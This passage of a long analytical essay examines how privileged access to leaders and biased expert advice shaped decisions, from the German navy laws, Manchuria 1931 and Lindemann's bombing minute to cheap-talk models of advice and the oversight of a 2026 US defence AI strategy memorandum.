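De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats all groups as facing the same political uncertainty. An example much cruder than his models shows why the amount matters. Without insulation, a programme is worth 100 a year to its creators while they hold power and nothing while their opponents do. With insulation, it is worth 70 every year, because the protections hamper it. The creators should therefore insulate it if they expect to hold power in less than 70% of future years. A group that expects to govern more often than that would rather leave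 the programme unprotected and keep its own freedom to act.

In his models, the groups also meet repeatedly, so each can spare the other's programmes, hoping for the same treatment later. He finds that such truces are easier to keep when either side might win. De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, concluded that where many people can block a law, only electorally weak groups insulate their policies from reversal, and that the conditions for insulation are rare. Insulation also often fails. More than half of the US federal agencies created after 1946 had disappeared by 1997, and political turnover in Congress and the White House was a major reason.

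De Figueiredo's groups compete in elections, but a faction with direct access may never have faced one. It depends on one person's favour, which it can lose. General Waldersee lost the Kaiser's favour by criticising his performance at manoeuvres. If de Figueiredo's reasoning carries over, such a faction resembles a group that does not expect to win again, and it has a strong motive to insulate whatever it has just won.

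### Legislation: the German navy laws

Alfred Tirpitz won over Kaiser Wilhelm II before he won over the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. Late in 1895 the admiral commanding the German navy complained directly to Wilhelm that the Imperial Navy Office was ordering too many cruisers and too few battleships. The head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet asked Tirpitz, then a rear admiral, for his opinion. On 3 January 1896 Tirpitz sent Wilhelm a report that supported building battleships and proposed committing the Reichstag to a long building programme. In June 1897 Wilhelm put him in charge of the Navy Office.

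Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support, but he needed the Reichstag to vote the money for ships. To avoid asking for a few ships each year and risking a refusal, he proposed a law that fixed the size of the fleet, the regular replacement of old ships and the date by which the navy would complete the programme (Weir 1982, *The Origins of German Seapower*). His plan called for 19 battleships, each with a service life of 25 years.

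He promoted it energetically. The Navy Office ran a press campaign, answered deputies' questions and gave some of them tours of the imperial shipyards. In January 1898, 251 supporters from business, including 78 presidents of chambers of commerce, met in Berlin to coordinate their lobbying. The Reichstag passed the law on 26 March. Weir quotes the historian Jonathan Steinberg, who observed that a small circle's closely guarded plan of 1896 had become the wish of a substantial majority.

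The navy law was therefore very different from the health ministry's contract. Its opponents heard about it, spoke against it and lost. The objection to it is that later Reichstags had to accept numbers that an earlier one had chosen.

Tirpitz returned in 1900 with a bill to double the number of battleships to 38. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Marine*, an index to the Reichstag's debates on naval matters, lists seven passages from the second reading alone on protecting the house's budget rights, so the deputies were aware of the danger to those rights. They still passed the bill on 12 June, by 201 votes to 103.

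Repealing the naval law would have been much harder than refusing one year's funding. An imperial law needed the consent of both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the council of state governments. If the Bundesrat was divided on a naval bill, the constitution gave Prussia the deciding vote whenever it wanted to keep existing arrangements, and Wilhelm was also king of Prussia. Moe's point about blocking repeal in the United States therefore applied to Germany too. The Reichstag could still refuse to fund a ship, but a deputy who proposed this was asking the house to ignore its own law.

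#### Automatic replacement

The average number of new ships needed each year is the size of the fleet divided by the service life of a ship. The amendment of 1908 cut the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20, which was already the figure for large cruisers. Hansard (1911), the record of Britain's parliament, contains most of the figures, which the minister for the navy gave in answer to a question.

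| Law | Battleships | Large cruisers | Service life | Average large ships a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38 | 14 | Battleships 25 years, cruisers 20 | 2.2 |
| 1906 | 38 | 20 | Battleships 25 years, cruisers 20 | 2.5 |
| 1908 | 38 | 20 | 20 years for both | 2.9 |
| 1912 | 41 | 20 | 20 years for both | 3.05 |

The long-run rate is 38/25 + 20/20 = 2.52 for 1906 and 58/20 = 2.9 for 1908. The 1908 amendment raised the rate by about 15 per cent without adding ships to the total.

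The counting rules also favoured the navy. According to a second answer in Hansard (1911), the 20 years ran from the Reichstag's first payment for the old ship to its first payment for the new one, so time in the shipyard counted as part of a ship's life. The law also counted eight small coastal vessels as battleships until they were replaced. The *Helgoland*, a modern battleship of more than 22,000 tons, replaced one of these vessels, the *Siegfried*, which displaced about 4,000 tons.

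#### Why Tirpitz kept coming back

The laws fixed the number of ships but could not control what each one cost. Two battleships of the same class, both begun in 1890, had cost 9.3 million and 11.23 million marks. According to Weir, a deputy complained during the 1898 debates that only the Krupp company could supply the guns and that its prices were already high enough.

Weir credits Tirpitz with sidestepping an attempt by the Catholic Centre Party to limit spending in the first law, but the government's own account suggests that some limit survived. According to the draft of the 1900 bill, printed with its explanatory memorandum in the Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle* (1900), the first law's limit on funds held back large ships. Higher prices and extra ammunition had nearly used up the 35 million marks meant for them. Without more money, the navy could start no large ships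 between 1901 and 1903.

The new draft had no overall limit, but it left funding to the annual budget. Its planners allowed an average of 87.6 million marks a year for building ships and added 12.4 million for other vessels, refits, technical improvements, and rising wages and material prices. The 12.4 million was a guess because, according to the memorandum, nobody could estimate these extra costs.

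In November 1905 Tirpitz wrote a memorandum informing the chancellor of his aims. According to *Obstacles, Success, and Risks* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024), he wanted to guarantee three large ships a year indefinitely by using a law to curtail the Reichstag's control of the naval budget. But the navy replaced ships when they reached a certain age, and many had been built at irregular intervals. The historian Lambi notes that under the law of 1900 only two new ships were due in 1906. Tirpitz needed an amendment by then to keep up his rate. Ships were also becoming more expensive as larger types were introduced.

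The amendment of 1906 added six large cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900. The amendment of 1908 allowed four large ships a year until 1911, after which the rate would have dropped to two. In 1912 Tirpitz obtained three more battleships. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Tirpitz Triumphant?*, judge that he had achieved his most important naval aim, a fleet of 61 capital ships that would renew itself within 20 years at three ships a year. Meanwhile the empire's debt had risen from about 2.3 billion marks in 1900 to 4.8 billion in 1910.

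Tirpitz's access to the Kaiser still mattered after the laws had passed. By 1908 Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow doubted whether the naval race with Britain was wise, but Wilhelm bluntly rejected any concession. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that Tirpitz used an effective veto to wreck successive chancellors' attempts to reach an agreement with Britain.

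The Reichstag never repealed the navy laws, but they failed because they did not bind Britain. Tirpitz had planned for two German capital ships to every three British ones, a ratio of 0.67. Bönker counts 26 modern German capital ships, finished or under construction, at the outbreak of war in 1914, against 45 British, a ratio of 0.58. Britain had raised taxes to build faster, while German governments struggled to find new revenue and critics wanted the army to come first. The fixed programme also had the kind of drawback Moe describes. Weir argues that Tirpitz's devotion to battleships left Germany with a fleet poorly suited to fighting Britain and slowed the development of submarines. The fleet survived the war, but its crews sank most of it in 1919 to keep it from the victors.

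### Fait accompli: Manchuria, September 1931

The Kwantung Army was a Japanese force of about 10,000 men that guarded a leased territory and a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On the night of 18 September 1931, some of its officers set off a small explosion on the railway near Mukden, blamed it on Chinese troops and attacked the Chinese barracks. Two staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the operation. The next day the cabinet in Tokyo decided to keep the fighting from spreading. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, had led the delegation to the London naval conference.

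The plotters needed more men because the Chinese forces in Manchuria greatly outnumbered them. The nearest were in the Korea Army, the Japanese garrison in Korea, under General Hayashi Senjūrō. Manchuria, unlike Korea at the time, did not belong to Japan, so Hayashi needed an order from the emperor to send troops across the border. The chief of the Army General Staff, Kanaya Hanzō, told him to wait.

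On 21 September the Kwantung Army sent many of its troops to the city of Jilin, which left Mukden thinly defended. That gave Hayashi an emergency to respond to, and he sent a brigade across the border without the order. Under Japan's military criminal code, a commander who moved troops beyond his authority without a compelling reason could face the death penalty.

Kanaya went to the palace the same day. He had hoped to bypass the cabinet and get the emperor's approval for the crossing, but the emperor's aides warned him that this would not work without the cabinet's agreement to fund it. Direct access to the emperor therefore did not get the army the approval it wanted. The right of supreme command still helped the army, because the cabinet controlled only the money and Wakatsuki could not order Hayashi to bring the brigade back.

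On 22 September the ministers acknowledged that the crossing had happened and agreed to fund it, without endorsing or condemning it. The emperor then approved the crossing after the fact and told Kanaya to be more careful in future.

Refusing the army became harder between 20 and 22 September. On 20 September, refusing reinforcements would have meant a quarrel with the army. By 22 September, the soldiers were already abroad, and refusing funds would have left them without supplies near a much larger enemy. The army minister might also have resigned and brought down the cabinet. Wakatsuki probably still had his best chance to refuse that day, because the emperor was waiting for the cabinet's decision, but he would have needed ministers who were willing to lose office over it.

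Reversal soon became even harder. Wakatsuki's cabinet fell in December, and in March 1932 the Kwantung Army set up the state of Manchukuo, which Japan later recognised and defended as an independent country. The League of Nations rejected Japan's position by 42 votes to 1 in February 1933, and in response Japan announced that it would leave the League. Despite its diplomatic isolation, Japan kept control of Manchukuo until the Soviet Union invaded in August 1945.

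Everyone knew what Hayashi had done, but nobody punished him. He became army minister in 1934 and prime minister in 1937.

### Withheld cooperation: the serving-officer rule

From 1900, Japanese ordinances required the army and navy ministers to be generals or admirals on active service. A serving officer could hardly join a cabinet against his superiors' wishes, so the army could decide whether there would be an army minister. A cabinet could not continue without one, so a prime minister who overruled the army on a policy risked losing his government.

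The army used this power in 1912. It wanted two new divisions for Korea, but the cabinet of Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi was trying to cut spending and refused. On 2 December the army minister, Uehara Yūsaku, took his resignation straight to the emperor without going through Saionji. This let him put the army's case to the throne alone and left Saionji with a vacancy to fill. The army would not name a successor, and the cabinet resigned three days later.

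The victory provoked a public revolt. Saionji's successor, the retired general Katsura Tarō, resigned after about two months, when large crowds surrounded parliament. In June 1913 the cabinet of the next prime minister, Admiral Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, removed the active-service requirement over the army staff's objections, so that a prime minister could turn to a retired general if the army refused to supply a serving one.

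No prime minister ever appointed a retired officer under the relaxed rule. A retired officer would still have had to run a ministry full of serving ones, so appointing him against their wishes would have caused more conflict. The possibility may have made the services less inclined to refuse a minister, but they still did so. In 1914 the navy withheld one from Kiyoura Keigo because he would not promise it money for ships, and he gave up trying to form a cabinet. The army also got its two divisions in 1915, when a friendlier government obtained the funds from parliament.

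The cabinet of Hirota Kōki restored the old rule in May 1936, three months after the army mutiny in Tokyo. The army said it wanted to stop retired generals who sympathised with the mutineers from returning as ministers. The concern was real, but the change also gave the army back its full veto. In January 1937 the army used the veto to keep out Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general who had reduced the army in the 1920s. In July 1940 it used the veto against the cabinet of Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa, who was resisting an alliance with Germany. The army minister, Hata Shunroku, resigned on 16 July, the army offered no replacement, and Yonai's cabinet fell the same day. Japan signed the alliance that September.

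The active-service requirement was an ordinance, which a cabinet could change with the emperor's approval and without a vote in parliament. This allowed the relaxation of 1913, but it also let Hirota reverse it easily. By Moe's reasoning, neither side had protected its victory from reversal. The question was settled only after Japan's defeat, when the occupation dissolved the armed forces and the constitution of 1947 required every minister to be a civilian.

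### Plans without alternatives: 1 August 1914

On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, shortly after Wilhelm II signed the order to mobilise, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It seemed to offer British and even French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and told the younger Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia.

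Moltke replied that this was impossible. By his own account, he told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, which had taken a full year to prepare. He warned that if Wilhelm insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. Wilhelm said that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. Moltke wrote this account a few months later, after losing his post, and had good reason to defend himself, although others who were present also recorded the quarrel.

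The General Staff had kept a separate plan for sending most of the army east, but stopped updating it in 1913. The remaining plan used thousands of trains on a fixed timetable to bring seven armies to the western border and one to the east. It also required German troops to seize Luxembourg's railways and the Belgian city of Liège within the first few days.

Direct access had helped create this situation well before the telegram arrived. Moltke needed only the Kaiser's approval for his war plans, and no minister could require him to keep a second plan up to date. A cabinet committee might have asked what Germany would do if France stayed out of a war. Wilhelm could have asked too, but his order on 1 August suggests he did not know how little choice the planners had left him.

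Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the General Staff's railway section, disputed Moltke's claim in a 1925 book. He worked out train movements to show that Germany could have had four armies in the east by mid-August while three defended the west. Staabs knew the railways well, but he had years to draw up his schedule and was not doing it during a war. His pride was also at stake, because Moltke's answer implied that the railway section could not have coped.

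Wilhelm's order to send almost everyone east that evening would probably have caused the chaos that Moltke described. Wilhelm could have made a much smaller change by letting the trains run to the western border and stopping the armies there. Moltke himself accepted that troops could move east once the western deployment was complete. Stopping at the border would have lost Germany its chance to surprise Liège and given France time to prepare, but it would have kept a western war avoidable for a few more days.

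Wilhelm briefly adopted part of that option. He ordered the division due to enter Luxembourg to halt, and Moltke went back to his headquarters in despair and refused to sign the written order. Late that evening, a telegram from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British. Wilhelm then told Moltke he could do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day. The plan for a quick victory over France failed at the Battle of the Marne in September.

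## How a single adviser shapes what a leader knows

Moltke told Kaiser Wilhelm that the army could not turn east. Moltke also wanted the western plan to go ahead, and the Kaiser had no way to tell how much of the advice came from that preference rather than from expertise.

Economists have modeled this problem since the early 1980s. Their models leave out friendship, rank and fear, which mattered a great deal at the Kaiser's court. But they describe precisely how much an expert with a stake in the outcome can credibly tell a leader, and when the leader would do better to let the expert decide.

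### What an interested expert can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced a model in which an adviser knows the true state of the world and a leader does not. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the leader cannot check it before she acts. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest version, in which the truth *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − *x*)², so she wants *a* to equal *x*. The adviser loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so he wants *a* to equal *x* + *b*, where *b* is his bias and is known to both of them.

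The truth might be the share of a budget that a weapon deserves. If *b* is 0.05 and the weapon deserves 40 per cent, the adviser wants it to get 45 per cent.

The leader cannot rely on exact reports. If she took every figure at face value, an adviser who knew that the truth was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get what he wanted. If she subtracted 0.05 from every report, he would report 0.50, and any larger correction would lead him to inflate the figure further.

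Vague reports can be truthful even when the adviser wants to exaggerate, because exaggerating by a whole category may move the leader further than the adviser wants. Suppose he can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and the leader responds with actions of 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. If the truth is 0.10, the adviser wants the leader to choose 0.15. He truthfully says "low", because 0.067 is closer to 0.15 than the 0.300 he would get by saying "middle".

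Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, derives the borders between such messages. An adviser who finds the truth exactly on a border must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it. The leader responds to each message with the midpoint of the interval it covers, so the two midpoints must be equally far from the border plus *b*. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit between 0 and 1 with some room left over, so the largest possible number of messages is the largest *N* for which

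*2N(N − 1)b < 1*

With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send three. The first interval has a length of (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one before.

| Message | What it tells the leader | The leader's action |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | The truth is between 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middle" | The truth is between 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
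| "High" | The truth is between 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

With this advice, the leader's expected loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, or 0.0159. Without any advice, she would choose 0.5 and lose 0.0833 on average. The advice therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss, even though the adviser has a known bias and uses only three vague words.

But the leader learns more from "low" than from "high". This adviser would like to say "high" anyway, so it covers more than half of all the possibilities. "Low" goes against his interest and narrows the possibilities much further. A leader whose adviser always favours a bigger programme should therefore pay most attention on the rare occasions when the adviser recommends a small one.

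As the bias grows, the number of credible messages falls. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly tell the leader anything. This hurts him too, since both do better on average when more information gets through. Advice can also fail when the bias is small. If the leader ignores everything the adviser says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and she is then right to ignore him. Economists usually study the most informative outcome instead, so their figures show the most that advice can achieve.

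### Handing over the decision

If the leader hands the decision to the adviser, he chooses *x* + *b* every time and she loses *b*². With a bias of 0.05 this is 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses by listening to him and deciding herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows more generally that a leader prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

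This result is uncomfortable for anyone who worries about privileged channels, because it seems to imply that the leader should let the adviser decide. An adviser who makes the decision himself uses everything he knows and misses what the leader wants by the same small amount each time. His advice is vague, so a leader who relies on it sometimes misses by a lot.

According to Ottaviani, delegating becomes worse than ignoring the adviser once the bias exceeds about 0.289. At 0.3, the adviser can say nothing credible, and letting him decide produces a loss of 0.09, which is more than the loss from ignoring him. A leader can also limit the delegation by letting the adviser choose any action up to 1 − *b*.

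| What the leader does | Loss if *b* = 0.05 | Loss if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Listens, then decides | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| Hands over the decision | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| Hands it over with an upper limit of 1 − *b* | 0.0023 | 0.0540 |

All of these choices depend on the leader knowing *b*. If she thinks it is 0.05 when it is really 0.3, she hands over the decision expecting to lose 0.0025 but loses 0.09. That is thirty-six times as much as she expected, and more than she would have lost without an adviser.

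Suppose instead that she keeps the decision but makes the same mistake about the bias, and responds to "low", "middle" and "high" as she did before. The adviser never says "low". He says "middle" when the truth is below about 0.217 and "high" the rest of the time. Her loss is about 0.061, nearly four times what she expected but still less than she would lose by delegating or by ignoring him. In this example at least, a leader who might be wrong about her adviser's bias has a good reason to keep the final say.

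A leader can also hand over a decision without noticing. Ottaviani points out that a naive leader, who does whatever the adviser recommends, has in effect delegated to him. Ottaviani also considers an adviser who cannot tell whether the leader is naive or sceptical, and who exaggerates more when she is more likely to discount his claims. If the chance that she is sceptical is *p* and his bias is *b*, he can settle on exaggerating by *b*/(1 − *p*). With even odds and a bias of 0.05, he exaggerates by 0.10. A sceptical leader subtracts this and learns the truth exactly, but a naive one loses 0.01, four times what she would lose by delegating openly.

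Delegation has no such advantage in some yes-or-no decisions. *Accept or Reject* models a case where an uninformed leader gets the same outcome by listening to the adviser as by delegating to him. The adviser recommends every good project and some bad ones, but he keeps the bad ones few enough that it still makes sense for the leader to accept his recommendations. The leader accepts more bad projects when the adviser is more biased.

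People in a laboratory behave somewhat better than these models predict. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), participants played managers and workers, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could listen to the worker and then choose one of three projects, or could let the worker choose and, if desired, rule some projects out. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance that both players want the same one is above 70 per cent, two if it is between about 52 and 70 per cent, and only one below that.

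Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely. But many kept the decision for themselves, and the messages they received were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing and distorted it when they did not. This is encouraging for everyday advice but a problem for a leader who judges an adviser by his record, because a long run of honest reports may come entirely from matters on which the two agreed.

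### Second opinions and the chain of command

A leader who relies on one adviser can consult a second. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other. Consulting the second always helps if the experts have opposed biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction. A single round of advice still leaves some information hidden, but the leader may learn everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

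This gives some theoretical support to Jerry Jones's habit, as White House staff secretary, of sending each proposal to the people most likely to oppose it. It also explains why a faction can surround a leader with several advisers and leave her no better informed, since advisers who all want the same programme may not provide a useful check on each other's briefings.

Many firms restrict who can write to the top, although letting everyone do so would provide second opinions. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) offers a reason other than saving the chief executive's time. In the model, set out in their working paper *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), a middle manager hires a subordinate from the same pool of talent that he came from. The head of the firm sees what the two produce together but cannot tell who contributed what.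 If the subordinate is good and the manager is weak, the subordinate would like to tell the head of the firm and take the manager's job.

The manager anticipates this when he hires. A good subordinate would raise the team's output, which helps the manager keep his post, but might also expose him. The easier it is for subordinates to go over his head, the less effort he puts into finding someone good, and he may deliberately hire someone weak. Making all communication pass through him removes the threat and gives him a reason to hire well, but the firm then learns less about bad managers.

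Friebel and Raith find that completely open communication is best only under certain conditions, such as when the head of the firm has some control over the manager's hiring, when future output matters more than present output, or when openness brings benefits unrelated to catching weak managers. Severance pay can replace restrictions on communication if output is verifiable and the manager's job is not much better than his alternatives.

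An early warning about a dangerous project, for example, is a benefit unrelated to catching weak managers. The theory therefore supports a chain of command much more for complaints about who deserves whose job than for information about whether a weapon works. It also assumes that nobody is allowed to go over the manager's head. A laboratory that silences its programme manager while a celebrated colleague writes to Washington has the disadvantages of both a strict chain of command and open access.

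### Lindemann and the bombing of Germany

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had been Winston Churchill's friend since the early 1920s. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann became his personal scientific adviser. He also ran a small statistical section that worked directly for Churchill. Lindemann joined the House of Lords in 1941 as Lord Cherwell.

Churchill had good reasons to trust Lindemann. In June 1940 Lindemann supported R. V. Jones, a young intelligence scientist who believed German bombers were navigating by radio beams. Henry Tizard, who had led the committee that brought radar into Britain's air defences, was sceptical, but Jones turned out to be right. In 1941 Lindemann prompted a study of photographs taken from British bombers. The study found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of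 it. The air force was unlikely to volunteer such a finding to the prime minister, so in this case Lindemann's direct access gave Churchill a very useful warning.

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a minute on what bombing could do to Germany. In German raids on Britain, he wrote, a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber would fly about 14 missions in its life and carry about three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons, so it could make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their load fell on the 58 largest German towns, most of the inhabitants, about a third of the German population, would lose their homes. Lindemann thought there was little doubt that this would break their spirit.

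Lindemann's multiplication is correct, since half of 10,000 bombers at 4,000 people each gives 20 million, and the 58 towns had about 22 million inhabitants. The problem was the figures he started from. Tizard expected about 7,000 bombers and thought it unsafe to count on more than a quarter of the bombs landing where the crews aimed them. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who ran operational research for the navy, later identified another mistake. Lindemann had assumed that every bomber built during the period would drop its whole lifetime's load within it, although a bomber that left the factory in June 1943 would barely have started.

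C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, made the dispute famous in *Science and Government* (1961). By his account, Tizard judged the estimate of destroyed houses to be five times too high, Blackett independently judged it six times too high, and the survey after the war found it ten times too high. The government went ahead, and people in Whitehall treated Tizard as a defeatist. Snow concluded that it is dangerous to give one scientist power among non-scientists, whether his judgement is good or bad.

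Snow was Tizard's friend, and critics disputed his account. They argued that the minute could not have started the bombing of German cities, because the Air Ministry had directed Bomber Command on 14 February 1942, more than six weeks earlier, to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers. The critics are right about the date. But the air force had adopted this policy partly because the study Lindemann had prompted showed that its crews could not find smaller targets at night.

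Lindemann's minute probably mattered more to the dispute over aircraft, which was still open in March. The navy wanted long-range aircraft for the war against submarines, and the army wanted aircraft too. A calculation that bombing could break Germany in little more than a year was a strong argument for leaving the bombers with Bomber Command. Blackett worked for the navy, so he was biased in the opposite direction, which made him the kind of second adviser that Krishna and Morgan recommend.

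There was some debate. After seeing the minute, Tizard wrote in April to Lindemann and to the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy but thought the figures could lead to a disastrous decision. The government also asked a judge, John Singleton, to examine what bombing could achieve, and he reported in May that he did not expect it to win the war on its own. But Tizard lacked Lindemann's close access to Churchill. His corrections went to Sinclair, who supported the policy, and to Lindemann, whose figures he was correcting.

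The model fits this case imperfectly, because its adviser knows the truth and slants it, whereas Lindemann seems to have believed his estimates. The effect on Churchill was similar, since the figure he received was too high by an amount he could not judge. But unlike the messages in the model, Lindemann's minute gave the numbers behind his estimates, which an informed reader could check, and Tizard and Blackett found the errors within weeks.

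### Teller, Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Secrecy makes such checking harder. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, co-founded the Livermore weapons laboratory in California and still worked there in the 1980s. Livermore was trying to build an X-ray laser, a device that would use a nuclear explosion in space to fire beams at Soviet missiles. Teller had known Ronald Reagan since the 1960s and had recommended George Keyworth for the job of president's science adviser.

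In December 1983, after an encouraging underground test, Teller wrote to Keyworth that the laser was entering its engineering phase. This suggested that the main scientific questions were settled and only building the weapon remained. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, knew the questions were still open. He drafted a letter to Keyworth correcting the claim, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it.

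A year later Teller wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Paul Nitze, who was preparing for arms talks with the Soviet Union. He described a far more powerful design that existed only as an idea. He suggested that a single device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles rose within its view. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel blocked that one too. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

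William Broad, a *New York Times* reporter, criticises Teller harshly in his account of the story, *Teller's War* (1992). Batzel can be partly defended, however, because Teller wrote under his own name and officials in Washington knew he was an enthusiast. They could have discounted his letters, much as a sceptical leader does in Ottaviani's model.

But the sceptical leader in that model knows how much to subtract. Keyworth, a physicist, might have made a fair guess, but Nitze was a negotiator with no access to the test data. Even if he had known that Teller tended to exaggerate, he could not have worked out from that whether the desk-sized weapon was five years away, fifty years away or impossible. Most of the people who could have told him were at Livermore, under Batzel.

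The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the dispute in 1988 and did not fully vindicate Woodruff. It reported that other laboratory officials had also made optimistic statements about the laser. Teller's defenders took this as support, since his claims stood out less than Woodruff's complaint implied. But if Teller and the laboratory's official representatives were all optimistic, government officials who consulted both gained very little from the second opinion.

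Useful criticism came from physicists at Los Alamos, the other main US weapons laboratory, who questioned whether flaws in Livermore's instruments had made the beam look brighter than it was. Los Alamos had an interest in casting doubt on its rival's claims, but it also had the clearances and skill to examine the data. The laser never became a weapon, and the government wound down the programme by the early 1990s.

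Woodruff kept to the chain of command, which stopped him from writing to Washington, but Teller was outside it and could write directly. Batzel could have made both men go through the laboratory or let both write to Washington. Under either rule, Keyworth and Nitze would have had a better chance of hearing that the laser was still a research project.

### The Pentagon's briefings on Iraq and al-Qaeda

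In 2002, as the Bush administration considered war with Iraq, a few Pentagon staff members working under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, searched old intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They thought the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed such links too readily, partly because its analysts assumed that a secular dictator would not work with religious extremists.

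They turned their findings into a briefing and gave it three times. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, heard it on 8 August and suggested they show it to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. They briefed Tenet on 15 August. On 16 September they presented it at the White House to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff.

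The staff changed the slides between audiences. The White House version included a slide alleging fundamental problems with how the intelligence agencies were assessing the evidence, which the staff had left out when they briefed Tenet. They also told the White House that an Iraqi intelligence officer was known to have met Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers, in Prague. The intelligence agencies seriously doubted that the meeting had taken place.

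In February 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the policy office had produced alternative intelligence assessments, some of which contradicted the consensus of the intelligence agencies, and had given them to senior decision-makers without clearly showing the disagreement. He found this inappropriate but neither illegal nor unauthorised, since the department's leaders had approved the work.

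Feith rejected the finding. He argued that his staff had criticised intelligence, which policy officials are entitled to do, and had not produced any of their own. His point about the value of criticism was reasonable. If the CIA was too cautious about links to Iraq and the policy office too eager to find them, a leader who heard both should have learned more than one who heard only the CIA.

Krishna and Morgan's best result depends on rebuttal, however, and the policy office had arranged for there to be none. Tenet had not seen one of the slides, so he could not answer it. He told a Senate committee in March 2004 that he had learned only the week before that the office had briefed the White House. Hadley and Libby knew that the briefers came from the Pentagon and disagreed with the CIA, but they could not easily judge how much of the evidence the CIA would have disputed, or why.

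The briefings' effect on the decision to invade is hard to judge. The administration had other reasons for war, chiefly its belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and several people who heard the briefing already took a harder line than the CIA. In 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the 9/11 Commission reported that it had found no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

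## Direct routes in US government AI programmes

Unlike Hindenburg and Katō, most of the officials who run the US government's AI programmes are civilians with lawful authority. But it is unclear whether Congress, the testers whose duties it set by law, and the public can see these officials' decisions in time to reverse them.

### The memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum on 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which presumably means that AI systems do not do quite what their users intend.

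Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show how this should work. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to help commanders manage a battle. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The leaders had six months to show a first version to its intended users.

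A single leader is easy to hold responsible, and a monthly report to the top of the department helps her get problems fixed quickly. The route is also public, since anyone can read the memorandum. But Michael has several roles in it. LexBlog notes that Hegseth made him the department's "single CTO", or chief technology officer, with authority to decide. An office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI officer has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. Michael also had to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement for a particular project unless the requirement comes from a statute. The board can send other obstacles higher up for an immediate decision.

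The same official therefore hears how fast the projects are moving and oversees the board that can suspend the rules slowing them down. The deputy secretary gets the same reports, along with a monthly ranking of the department's other AI projects by speed and impact. Based on Krishna and Morgan's model, he probably learns little from a second adviser who leans the same way as the first. A tester who thinks a project is moving too fast can still write to him but has no monthly report of her own.

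Hegseth also ordered faster work on initiatives listed in a classified annex. Members of Congress may be able to read the annex, but the public cannot tell what the initiatives are or which rules they bypass.

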